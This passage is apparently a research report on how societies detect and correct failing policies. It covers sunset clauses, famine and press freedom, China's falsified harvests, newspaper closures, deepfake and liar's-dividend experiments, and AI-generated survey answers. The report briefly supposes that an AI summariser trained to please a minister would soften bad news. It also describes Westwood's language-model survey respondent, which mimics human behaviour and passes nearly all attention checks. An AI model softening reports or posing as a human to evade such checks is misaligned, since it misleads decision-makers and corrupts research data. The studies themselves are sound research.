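If people might never see a reason to reverse an arrangement, its drafters could require them to reconsider it on a fixed date. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 20 years, unless renewed. Because AI might greatly speed up events, he suggests the limit could instead be a set amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years.

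MacAskill's example of success is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

Ordinary legislation offers a longer record through *sunset clauses*, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature extends it. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) concentrates on emergency and counter-terrorism laws and finds that the clauses often fail to end these laws. Sixteen sections of the USA Patriot Act, the surveillance law that followed the attacks of September 2001, were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress renewed the act several times after very limited evaluation.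 Reviews elsewhere have suffered from short debates, poor attendance and inadequate information. In a foreword, the British peer Philip Norton warns that an expiry date can even weaken the initial scrutiny, because legislators assume that someone will look properly later.

The questioning powers of Australia's domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, show several of these problems. Parliament created them in 2003, along with a power to detain people for up to seven days, and set them to expire after three years. According to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security, which reviews the powers, its predecessor recommended a five-year extension in 2005 and the government chose ten. In 2012 an independent monitor reported that nobody had shown him any scenario, real or hypothetical, that required the detention power. Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016) note in *The Dangers of Sunsets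 in National Security* that ASIO had never asked to use it. Parliament still extended the whole scheme in 2014, before the next scheduled review, and didn't remove the detention power until 2020.

Parliament received a clear signal in that episode but did not act on it for eight years. The 2025 renewal came closer to happening without signals. A new review of the questioning powers had begun in 2023 but lapsed without a report when an election was called. By late August 2025 the powers were less than two weeks from expiring. The committee's *Review of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Amendment Bill (No. 1) 2025* records that it agreed "not to seek evidence" on an 18-month extension because time was short. The committee reported within three days, and a fuller inquiry followed.

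A second bill proposed to drop the expiry date. Wallace, a member of parliament, argued in the speech *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Amendment Bill (No. 2) 2025* that even a permanent law is "always subject to amendment, always", which describes purely formal reversibility. Parliament kept an expiry date, but in August 2026 it extended the powers for three more years and widened them, as reported in Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *ASIO's "Police State" Compulsory Questioning Regime Has Been Expanded* (2026).

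Repeated renewal does not prove that a law is bad. The same monitor who opposed detention found the questioning power useful and its safeguards impressive. Expiry dates seem to work better for routine rules. Since 2003, Australian law has made most regulations lapse after ten years unless the government remakes or exempts them. An official review cited by Molloy and colleagues found the system effective overall. An AI settlement would probably resemble security law more than routine regulation, because it would involve secrecy, rivalry between countries and fear of letting it lapse.

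Mandatory reviews can become a formality. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a state of emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. The act also requires each house of Congress to meet every six months "to consider a vote" on ending it (GovInfo). Both houses have treated such votes as optional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and as of 2019 six later presidents had renewed it every year (Good Authority, 2019).

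Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision took that power away. Still, Dayton testified in *There's Bipartisan Consensus on Reforming the National Emergency System* that Congress began reviewing emergencies in 2019 and had since taken bipartisan action to end them in nearly every case. A neglected review procedure can therefore come back into use when legislators find a reason to care.

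The waiting-time example shows that a scheduled review is less effective when channels are weak. Suppose the review guarantees that legislators will end a settlement if they know it is failing, which raises the chance of a remedy in that year from 0.5 to 1. The review would then end a failing settlement 64% of the time with strong channels (0.8 × 0.8) and only 16% of the time with weakened ones (0.4 × 0.4). With weakened channels, the vote still takes place on schedule, but legislators usually have no evidence of failure.

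A review can also produce its own evidence. Molloy and colleagues recommend writing the conditions for review into the law, including an independent reviewer who reports to the legislature. They also describe clauses that require officials to collect data from the start, so that the reviewer has data to examine. A reviewer of an AI arrangement would need access to the AI systems and to some information that did not pass through them.

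Drafters could go further and make the settlement end unless its supporters show that it works. Missing evidence would then count against renewal, which is the most direct answer to premise 4. But this would also end good settlements whose benefits were hard to prove, and if an agreement on advanced AI lapsed, there might be no rules to replace it. Legislators facing that risk with only a few days to decide could reasonably vote to extend an arrangement they knew very little about.

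## Historical studies: what happened when reporting weakened

The waiting-time example used invented probabilities to show how weak feedback channels could prolong a failure. Economists and historians have studied real places where a channel closed or never existed. Their cases predate generative AI, and the most serious involve famine.

### Famine and the free press

India suffered famines until the last years of British rule, including a major one in Bengal in 1943. The economist Amartya Sen argues that they stopped after independence in 1947 because elected governments had to answer to opposition parties and independent newspapers. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) quotes him calling a free press and an active opposition "the best early-warning system" for a country at risk of famine.

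Newspapers could prevent famine in two ways. They can tell a government where people are going hungry, which helps only if the government doesn't already know. They can also tell voters and the government's opponents, so that ministers lose political support if they do nothing. This can work even on a government that knows about the hunger and would rather not act.

Sen contrasts India with China, where a famine between 1958 and 1961 killed between 16.5 and 29.5 million people, according to estimates cited by him and the economist Jean Drèze. India had no famine on that scale after independence. But comparing two countries can't isolate the effect of the press, especially since China's government had itself severely disrupted the country's farming.

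### China's false harvests

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. The government forced farmers into communes, and about 41 million people left farm work. Harvests soon fell, but local officials competed to please Mao by exaggerating them. Between July and September 1958, the highest rice yield they claimed rose from about 24 tonnes a hectare to about 450.

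*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) compares the grain harvests that 22 Chinese provinces reported for 1958 with later corrected figures. Every province had exaggerated, by between 13% and 308%. Leaders in Beijing knew that the reports were inflated and marked them down, but by far too little. The vice premier in charge of agriculture allowed for exaggeration and still estimated the harvest at 425 million tonnes, when it was actually about 200 million.

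The government believed it had a surplus of grain, so in 1959 it cut the area sown with grain by about a tenth. It also took more grain from farmers and exported a record amount, although that year's harvest fell by 15%.

Other channels might have exposed the mistake, but the government had shut them down or taken control of them. It had banned private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. The official press celebrated record yields, and local officials staged tours for visiting leaders. Local governments controlled the statistical bureaus. The head of the national statistics office advised provincial directors to report whatever pleased their leaders, but to keep the real numbers in case Beijing asked.

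To find out who knew about the famine, Fan and colleagues looked at what each level of government did with grain. Beijing decided how much each province had to send away, and provincial officials decided how much of the rest to sell back to hungry villages. If both knew about the famine, both should have helped the worst-hit places.

| Year | Estimated excess deaths | Net grain trade | Provinces returned more grain where famine was worse | Beijing took less grain where famine was worse |
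|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 4.1 million | 4.2 million tonnes exported | Yes | No |
| 1960 | 10.1 million | 2.7 million tonnes exported | Yes | No |
| 1961 | 2.1 million | 4.5 million tonnes imported | On some measures | Yes |

Provincial officials thus acted about two years before Beijing did. Beijing had shown it could respond to a bad harvest when it took less grain from flooded provinces in 1954 and 1956. Fan and colleagues conclude that Beijing was largely unaware of the famine in 1959 and 1960.

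Some historians reject that conclusion. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, cites a telephone report of 25 April 1958 from the Communist Party's central office that described severe food shortages and starvation in 16 provinces and regions. Later that year the party leadership received a report on Luliang county in Yunnan and its neighbours, where nearly 24,000 people had died. Mao praised the report and treated the deaths as a provincial mistake that officials had already corrected. Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, also argues that Mao received many reports and continued the Great Leap.

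Zhou also found plenty of evidence of suppressed signals. In Guizhou province, a local party secretary had about 100 letters of complaint confiscated. One letter, addressed to Mao, described mass starvation and exaggerated harvests, and its author was sentenced to hard labour.

The grain records show what Beijing did, but they are evidence of what it knew only if its leaders would have helped once they knew, and Zhou disputes that they would have. The cut in planting is better evidence of ignorance, at least about the size of the harvest, because even leaders who didn't care how many villagers died would have wanted grain for the cities and for export. Both accounts may be partly right. Beijing may have heard about hunger in many places, but its belief in a huge harvest may have made it easy to blame local officials instead of the policy. In that case, the correction chain failed at the step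 where leaders had to trace the harm to its cause.

The way the state collected grain also made false reports more damaging. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found in *Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that, unusually, death rates were higher in rural areas that grew more food per person. The government based its demands on expected harvests and took a larger share from productive regions, so an overestimate left those regions with too little. After the famine, Mao remarked that "without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below".

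### Newspapers and relief in Indian states

Comparing states within one democracy better tests what newspapers contribute. In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, Besley and Burgess (2002) studied India's 16 main states from 1958 to 1992. They asked whether state governments distributed more public food when harvests fell and spent more on disaster relief when floods damaged crops. They compared each state with itself over time and accounted for nationwide changes in each year.

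Governments responded more strongly where people bought more newspapers. In a state with median circulation, a 10% fall in food production was associated with a 1% rise in public food distribution. In a state at the 75th percentile, the rise was 2.28%. Relief spending after floods followed the same pattern.

Only newspapers in regional languages made a difference, while the circulation of Hindi and English papers had no clear effect. This makes it less likely that the result arose simply because states with more readers were better educated or better run, since general social progress would probably have raised the circulation of all three. Regional papers were also more likely to cover local disasters, and people who depended on state relief were more likely to be able to read them.

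Besley and Burgess also used newspaper ownership to predict circulation, since papers owned by political parties tended to sell less. This produced a larger estimate of circulation's effect. This check is less convincing, because states where parties own many newspapers may differ in other ways that affect relief.

They argue that newspapers work mainly through political pressure, because politicians who want to be re-elected make more effort when voters are likely to hear about it. Governments also responded more strongly when election turnout was high and parties competed closely, which fits that account. But the study measures government action and doesn't establish how many people went hungry. Even in the states with more newspaper readers, the extra food was modest compared with the fall in production.

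### Bihar and the hunger that made less news

Bihar, a state with low newspaper circulation, had a severe drought in 1966 and 1967. Officials declared a famine there in April 1967. Myhrvold-Hanssen argues that the crisis met Sen's own description of famine, a sudden collapse in how much people eat, and so counts against the claim that India has prevented every famine since independence.

One survey found that daily intake in parts of Bihar fell from 2,200 calories per person to nearly 1,200. Another put it at about 1,450 in the worst-hit areas, where labourers were eating much less than farmers with land. The state's death rate in 1967 was 13.9 per thousand, compared with a normal rate of about 10.

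These figures are uncertain, but they are enough to refute the strongest version of Sen's claim, that a democracy with a free press never has a famine. They are weaker evidence against the claim that such a country avoids the worst famines. Bihar's excess deaths were roughly 0.4% of its population, while Fan and colleagues estimate an excess death rate of 5% to 10% in China's worst-hit provinces.

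A free press can also neglect whole groups. Sudan had competitive elections and a free press in the late 1980s, when an exceptionally severe famine struck the south. The south had few seats in the national assembly, and according to Myhrvold-Hanssen, the newspapers largely ignored southerners.

Sen himself stresses that chronic hunger is a further limit. Newspapers give ordinary undernourishment less attention than famine because it is less dramatic and changes little from day to day. When Myhrvold-Hanssen wrote, India had been a democracy for more than fifty years, but 53% of its children under five were malnourished. Journalists seem much better at exposing sudden disasters than slow or permanent harm, which a society needs regular surveys and statistics to detect.

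### When American newspapers closed

Newspaper closures in the United States let researchers study the loss of one feedback channel while elections, courts and free speech remain. In *Financing dies in darkness?*, Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) examined 204 closures between 1996 and 2015, counting dailies that merged or cut back to fewer than four issues a week. They looked at the interest that local governments paid on municipal bonds, which are loans from investors for projects such as schools and roads.

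Three years or more after a closure, borrowing costs were 5 to 11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher. Gao and colleagues put the extra cost at about $650,000 per bond issue, assuming a rise of 10 basis points on $65 million over ten years. That rise is close to their estimate for revenue bonds, which depend on the income from a particular project and had the largest increase in borrowing costs. The rise for bonds of all kinds was 5.5 basis points, which would cost about $360,000.

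A declining local economy could both close a newspaper and raise borrowing costs, so Gao and colleagues matched each county that lost a paper with a neighbouring county of similar population that had its own paper. Borrowing costs rose by 7.3 basis points more in the counties with closures. Closures had no clear effect in counties that started with four or more papers.

Another test used Craigslist, a classified advertising website that spread gradually across the country and took advertising away from newspapers. Its arrival nearby raised the chance of a newspaper closure by about ten percentage points and borrowing costs by four to six basis points. This supports the claim that losing newspapers raises borrowing costs, but it is a poor guide to how much, because Craigslist probably affected borrowing in other ways too, such as by weakening papers that stayed open. If it closed papers in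 only one county in ten, each closure would have to add more than 40 basis points to account for the whole increase.

Lenders may charge a town more after its newspaper closes because they know less about the town or because its government has become worse. Gao and colleagues found signs of both. After closures, bond prices varied more from one trade to the next, which suggests that investors were less well informed, and public payrolls and deficits grew.

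Bell, a city of about 37,000 people near Los Angeles, is an extreme example. Its newspaper closed in the late 1990s. Residents had been suspicious of their officials for years but could not interest other media. In 2010 the *Los Angeles Times* investigated and found that the town manager was earning $787,637 a year. Prosecutors charged eight officials within about two months.

Companies also seem to behave worse after a local newspaper closes. In *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter analysed 26,450 violations of federal rules, such as those on pollution and workplace safety, at 10,647 sites owned by listed companies. In the three years after a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

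Brad Greenwood and Ted Matherly found that federal corruption charges rose by 6.9% after a major daily newspaper closed, Greenwood writes in the Columbia Journalism Review's *When Local Newspapers Die, Corruption Festers* (2025). A comparable analysis of Brazil showed a similar pattern. Greenwood and Matherly couldn't establish why, because neither the number of public records requests nor the number of articles about officials was clearly linked to corruption cases.

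These two studies count only the misconduct that regulators and prosecutors caught. Other misconduct may have stayed hidden because no reporter was looking, so the true increases could be larger. The counts also show that other channels kept catching offenders after the newspapers were gone.

The internet didn't make up for the loss. Greenwood and Matherly found that online news sites had no measurable effect on corruption. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between states with high and low internet use, although their data end in 2015 and the estimates are imprecise.

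### Growth figures checked from space

Official statistics can be misleading even when published on schedule. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared governments' growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night. Places usually become brighter as their economies grow, and a government can't easily fake the light. If all governments reported honestly, a given increase in light should correspond to about the same reported growth in autocracies as in democracies.

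The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* summarizes a study of 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, which found that autocracies overstated yearly growth by about 35%. At that rate, an autocracy would report true growth of 2% as 2.7%, and after twenty years its economy would look about 15% larger than it was.

The gap remained after Martinez allowed for many differences, such as in their industries, that might make light track growth differently in autocracies. The gap was also wider when governments had more reason to exaggerate growth. An early version of the study, Martinez (2018), *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, lists years of low growth, the run-up to elections and the period after a country lost its eligibility for foreign aid.

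The kinds of figures that governments inflated also point to deliberate manipulation. In the Harris School of Public Policy interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez says that autocracies avoid inflating numbers that outsiders can check, such as international trade. They mostly exaggerate public investment and government spending. His method can't show whether rulers are deceiving the public or officials are deceiving their rulers. If officials are deceiving their rulers, as in China in 1958, the rulers may base decisions on the false figures.

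### Missing signals and false ones

The closure studies apply most directly to AI if it reduces newspapers' income and more of them close. They are a poor guide to the damage that fakes might do. People can notice the gap a closed newspaper leaves, as the residents of Bell did, but a false report can hide the gap and lead officials to act confidently on wrong information. China's government cut planting during a food shortage because it believed it had too much grain. A lack of news alone probably would not have led it to do that.

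A flood of AI-made fakes would differ from China's false harvest reports in two ways. First, Chinese officials all had a motive to exaggerate, so leaders in Beijing at least knew in which direction to correct the figures. AI lets anyone make fakes easily, including people who want to invent failures, so officials might not know which way the errors ran. Second, fakes from outsiders don't silence true reports. A government that received thousands of invented complaints could still send inspectors, and newspapers could still publish accurate reports.

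The closer parallel to 1959 would be a minister who relies on an AI system to select and summarise reports, as the Tang emperors relied on their eunuchs. If developers had trained the system to please its users, it might soften bad news much as provincial officials did. The minister would need independent information, such as satellite measurements of light.

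## Experiments on synthetic media and false claims of fakery

Synthetic media could lead people to believe false reports, as China's leaders did in 1959, or to reject true ones. Researchers test these harms separately. They test the first by showing people fakes and counting how many believe them, and the second by showing people genuine evidence along with a claim that it is fake.

### Believing fakes

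Early research suggested that *deepfakes*, videos that AI has altered or fabricated, were no more deceptive than other false news. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger worked with a professional actor to fabricate a scandal about former US presidential candidate Elizabeth Warren. In autumn 2020 they ran two experiments with 5,724 Americans. In the first, they placed the scandal in a mock Facebook feed as video, audio or text. The video and text each deceived 42% of people, and the audio deceived 44%, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video didn't damage opinions of Warren significantly more than an ordinary attack advertisement did.

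Those figures are now mostly out of date, because the video generators of 2020 were much cruder than today's. Another result from the same research may still hold. When participants had to pick out fakes from a set of news clips, 89% recognised a fake of Donald Trump announcing his resignation, but only 21% recognised one of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about tax. A fabricated complaint about a late benefit payment would be more like the Clinton clip.

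People are only slightly better than chance at recognising recent AI video. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025 with clips from three current generators, Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Each person judged 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them real. They were right about 61.5% of the AI clips and 63.5% of the real ones, where guessing would give 50%. Viewers were about 1.6 times as likely to call a real clip real as to call an AI clip real, so by the reasoning of the building-inspector example, a viewer's judgement that a clip is real is very weak evidence that it is.

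In the study by Xue and colleagues, participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The least accurate quarter were right 45% of the time but were 62% certain on average. The most accurate quarter were right 82% of the time but were only slightly more certain, at 67%.

Average accuracy was similar in other tests, but it depended heavily on the clip. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 silent clips to 87 people without professional experience of AI or video production. Viewers were right 79% of the time about clips AI had animated from a still image, but only 43% of the time about clips Veo 3 had made from a written description. They mistook real footage of nature for AI about half the time. The study used only six clips for each method, so a couple of unusually convincing clips could have shifted these figures. A much larger test of crisis footage,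 *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), collected three judgements on each of about 16,000 generated videos and 1,800 real ones. Reviewers, who could also answer "uncertain", were right in 60.3% of judgements on the generated videos and 71.9% on the real ones.

Fake audio may be even harder to detect. Sarfraz and colleagues cite research in which people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time. An expert who runs a project analysing suspected deepfakes told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that audio seemed to be the easiest kind of deepfake to make and the hardest to detect.

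Knowing that AI wrote a text may not do much to protect readers from being persuaded by it. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. Some messages were labelled as written by AI and others as written by a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the messages were equally persuasive under either one, moving opinions by almost ten points. This is reasonable if the arguments were good, but more worrying when a message reports an experience that nobody had, because the value of such a message depends on a real person having written it.

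A fake can do damage even when viewers suspect it is fake. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports an experiment in which deceptive clips reduced support for the politicians they targeted, and fact-checks did not fully restore that support.

All the detection tests asked people to look for AI, which probably made them more suspicious than they would be while scrolling through a feed. But the tests also withheld information that people normally have, such as who posted a clip and whether any news organisation has confirmed it. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) also found that most political deepfakes are not meant to deceive.

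### Disbelieving true evidence

People reject real footage even when nobody has told them it is fake. In the 2020 experiments, 50% of Republicans but 20% of Democrats accepted a genuine recording of Barack Obama hinting at a deal with Russia's president after an election. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to doubt a real clip of Donald Trump urging caution about COVID-19. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the war in Sudan, found a similar pattern in comments on deepfakes posted online. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI, and people mostly judged the clips by the source and by their own political views.

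Such doubt does not prove that a liar's dividend exists. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments that tested for the effect with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about one of four real scandals in which a politician, now out of office, had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. Some watched a video of the remarks and others read a transcript. Participants then saw a response that the researchers had written for the politician.

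The false denials used two strategies. One appealed to *informational uncertainty*, telling people that nobody can know what is true with so much misinformation around. The other, *oppositional rallying*, blamed the story on political opponents and called on supporters to resist them.

Both strategies worked when the scandal was reported in text. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Either denial lowered that share by 10 to 12 percentage points, to between 32% and 34%. An exact repeat in November 2022 found a drop of about 9 points. The denials also won over some members of the opposing party, though they had a smaller effect there than in the politician's own party.

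The denials mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests found a gain, and that was for oppositional rallying in November 2022. Schiff and colleagues offer several possible reasons for that result. The survey took place just after national elections, when party loyalty may have been stronger, and the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8% since the first experiment. If growing awareness was the cause, denials of video should work better now, but one positive result isn't enough to establish a trend.

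It is also unclear how the denials worked. When participants in the fifth experiment were asked directly whether the politician had made the remarks, 44% of those who saw no response believed the politician had, compared with about 36% of those who saw either denial. Three earlier experiments with vaguer questions found no significant change in belief. Some participants may have accepted that the scandal was real but liked a politician who fought back.

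### Silence, denial and apology

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that politicians shown in a damaging video were rated higher if they falsely called it a deepfake than if they apologised. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two US state politicians slurring their words, and said the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either the politician's claim that the video was a deepfake or the politician's apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, they rated politicians who claimed the video was a deepfake 1.22 points higher on average than those who apologised.

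The gap between calling the video fake and apologising is about one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, and is far larger than any effect in the American experiments. But an apology for being drunk at work confirms the offence, so the gap could reflect the harm done by confessing as much as any benefit from lying. Suppose a politician would have 40% support after staying silent, 30% after apologising and 40% after calling the video fake. The lie would gain ten points over an apology but none over silence.

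Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only 0.20 of the 1.22 points came from people becoming more inclined to think the video was fake, which suggests that confession matters a lot. Even that part is uncertain, because an apology also tells viewers that a video is real. Without a group that saw no response, it is unclear how much the denial increased doubt and how much the apology reduced it.

| Evidence | False claim of fakery compared with | Result for the politician |
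|---|---|---|
| Text (Schiff and colleagues) | Silence | Support higher by 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations |
| Text (Schiff and colleagues) | Apology | Support higher by 0.10 standard deviations |
| Text (Schiff and colleagues) | Plain denial | No significant difference |
| Video (Schiff and colleagues) | Silence | Support higher in one test of four |
| Video (Grohmann and colleagues) | Apology | Leadership rating higher by about one standard deviation |

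The comparison with a plain denial best isolates what fear of misinformation adds to an ordinary lie. For text, the experiment detected little or no added effect, and neither paper made this comparison for video. Comparing a denial with an apology still helps explain politicians' choices. Grohmann and colleagues argue that before deepfakes, someone caught on video could not realistically deny it. If denial has become believable enough to work better than confession, fewer politicians will confess.

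The German participants were also an unusual audience. Their average age was about 30, most were students, and they did not know the politicians and could not vote for them. This made them impartial but left them with little to go on except the clip and the response. Voters who have followed a politician for years might be harder to persuade, or more eager to believe a denial from their own side.

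Of the two studies, only the American experiments tested whether a single denial lowers trust in the media compared with silence, and they did not find that it does. A third or fewer of the participants trusted the media to begin with, and one statement about one story may be too little to change a general attitude. However, trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, and 0.09 lower after a plain denial than after an apology. Schiff and colleagues suggest that apologies may raise trust by confirming that reporters got the story right.

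Grohmann and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the deepfake claim and the apology, but their sample was only large enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.42 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a drop of 0.12. Participants who thought the video was fake trusted the media less, although their distrust may have come first. Both studies exposed people to a denial only once, so they can't show what years of such denials would do.

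### Real recordings dismissed as fakes

In September 2025 a video showed someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. The White House told reporters that it showed a contractor doing regular maintenance, according to Newsday. Hours later, President Trump said the video was probably AI-generated. He added, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI" (Smith, 2025, in Fortune).

The bag incident was trivial, and the White House's own statement contradicted the president. Other denials have concerned the conduct of governments. Schiff and colleagues cite a Spanish foreign minister who responded to images of police violence in Catalonia in 2017, years before convincing AI images were widely available, by saying he had seen fake photos, some dating back to 2012. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that after riots in France in October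 2026, President Macron accused foreign leaders of spreading AI-generated imagery but did not identify which images he meant. Some may well have been fake, but an accusation that doesn't identify specific images also casts doubt on genuine footage, and nobody can check it.

False suspicion can also hurt governments that are telling the truth. Schiff and colleagues write that a video showing Gabon's president in good health was called a deepfake, and that this claim helped provoke a failed military coup.

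Nobody has a reliable count of how often people falsely claim that authentic recordings are AI-generated. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, runs a group of experts who examine suspicious recordings for journalists and fact-checkers. In about a third of the cases they analysed, someone had falsely labelled authentic material as AI-generated. Such claims are therefore common among the disputed recordings that reach specialists, but probably much rarer among recordings in general.

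*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a commander on trial at the International Criminal Court who says that someone cloned his voice in a recording of an unlawful order. It argues that such a claim can have procedural value even if it doesn't persuade the judges. Prosecutors may, for example, have to spend time and money proving that the recording is authentic.

### Provenance, detectors and fact-checks

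Technical marks can identify either fakes or genuine recordings, and each kind of mark addresses a different harm. A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that an AI generator adds to its output. In October 2026, fact-checkers at Lead Stories used OpenAI's verification tool to find one in a viral video of a police officer rescuing a bear cub (*FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub*, 2026). A more relevant fake showed a large British protest and an interview with a man complaining about the cost of living and hospital waiting lists. Full Fact reports in *Cost of living protest video is AI generated* that both the sound and the picture contained a watermark.

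A watermark is strong evidence that AI made or altered a clip, but the lack of one proves little, because some generators don't add watermarks and people may be able to remove them. Watermarks are therefore more useful for exposing fakes than for defending genuine recordings against false claims that they are fake.

*Content provenance* standards can do more for genuine recordings. The C2PA standard, developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a record of a file's origin and editing history. Neither Schiff and colleagues nor Grohmann and colleagues tested whether such a record would defeat a politician's false claim that a recording is fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno caution in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024) that marks work only if people understand them and trust the companies behind them.

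Detection software is less reliable on the kind of footage witnesses often produce. WITNESS (2025) reports that detectors are highly accurate on a clear recording of one person speaking to the camera, but less effective on poor-quality footage and across different languages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that detectors fall behind each new generation of AI models and sometimes flag genuine phone footage as fake. When Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking organisation, ran a video of a protester shooting at police through several detectors, one put the chance that it was AI-generated at 17%, while another gave 65% confidence that it was.

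People also trust poor-quality footage less. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) added a faint, moving double image to a genuine educational video about viruses. In two experiments with about 340 Americans each, viewers found the distorted version less credible than the original. The subject was uncontroversial and the distortion artificial, but the result suggests that a witness with a bad camera is at a disadvantage even before anyone claims the footage is fake.

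Fact-checks have had mixed results. In the second American experiment, a fact-check that rejected the politician's denial eliminated the gain in support, but this was an easy test because the gain was only 0.08 standard deviations. Participants also read the correction immediately after the denial, whereas a real one may arrive days later and reach fewer people. AI systems can help to deliver corrections. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to one made people less likely to believe false stories, but didn't give them a lasting ability to spot such stories themselves.

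### From scandals to policy failures

A politician's offensive remark is a single event that one recording can prove. Policy failures usually leave several kinds of evidence, as Flint's did, and anyone claiming fakery would have to discredit all of them.

The text experiments may therefore be more relevant to policy than the video ones, because people mostly learn about policy failures from written reports and statistics. A drop in opposition of 10 to 12 points could matter to a minister deciding whether to admit a mistake. But participants had only a short transcript and could not look for confirmation. They were also members of the public, and correcting a policy often depends more on judges, auditors and legislators, who have time to check evidence and the power to demand more.

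Video matters most where outsiders cannot see harm happen, as in prisons, at borders and in wars. During the protests in Iran in January 2026, the authorities shut down almost all internet and telephone services, which limited the images that reached the outside world and made it easier for false ones to spread, DW reported. *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* (Chopra, 2026) reports that seven AI-generated videos of the protests drew about 3.5 million views. Both supporters and opponents of the government had made them. Under those conditions, a genuine video of a shooting may be the only evidence available. A government that calls it fake can cite real examples of fakery while blocking other sources that could confirm it.

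## Tests of AI-generated answers in opinion surveys

Most people who dislike a policy never film anything or write to an official, so governments learn what they think mainly by asking them. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, write that surveys help officials detect things such as vaccine hesitancy, housing stress and demand for infrastructure. AI could spoil this signal if a program answered surveys while posing as a person, or if an organisation questioned simulated people instead of real ones.

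### How surveys find people

Official surveys on subjects such as employment usually begin with a random sample of addresses. Their main problem, which is older than AI, is that fewer and fewer people agree to take part. The response rate for the Current Population Survey, which the US government uses to calculate unemployment, fell from about 90% in the early 2010s to about 70% in 2024. In October 2023, Britain's statistics office temporarily stopped publishing its usual employment estimates because too few people were answering its Labour Force Survey.

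Online panels are faster and cheaper. People sign up with a company, fill in a profile and answer surveys for small payments. The company selects or weights them so the sample resembles the population. To catch careless people and simple bots, researchers look for implausibly fast answers and add attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular option. Some companies manage their own panel, while others pass on respondents from many suppliers and know less about them.

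### Westwood's artificial respondent

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an artificial respondent to test whether these checks still work. One part of the program reads each survey page, including pictures and video, and enters answers with human-looking pauses, mouse movements and typing errors. The other part, OpenAI's language model o4-mini, chooses the answers. For each survey, the model receives an invented identity with an age, income, education, party and home state, and it keeps a record of its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent with them. One invented 88-year-old reported having three children but spending no time at children's sports, because hers had grown up.

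Westwood gave the program 20 published attention checks, 300 times each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. Some researchers also set tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. The program declined 97.7% of these.

One extra sentence of instructions biased the answers. The program named China as America's main military rival 86.3% of the time, but only 11.7% of the time after Westwood told it never to give answers that were negative towards China.

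Westwood then analysed seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average, and he calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have put the other candidate ahead. The number is small because the race was close. A one-point lead in a poll of 1,600 is a lead of 16 people, so 17 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse it. Careful readers would already treat such a result as a tie, and Westwood estimates that it would take 55 to 97 fakes to give the other candidate a lead outside the margin of error. If 1,600 people opposed a new charge by 70% to 30%, it would take more than 640 fakes to create a false majority in favour.

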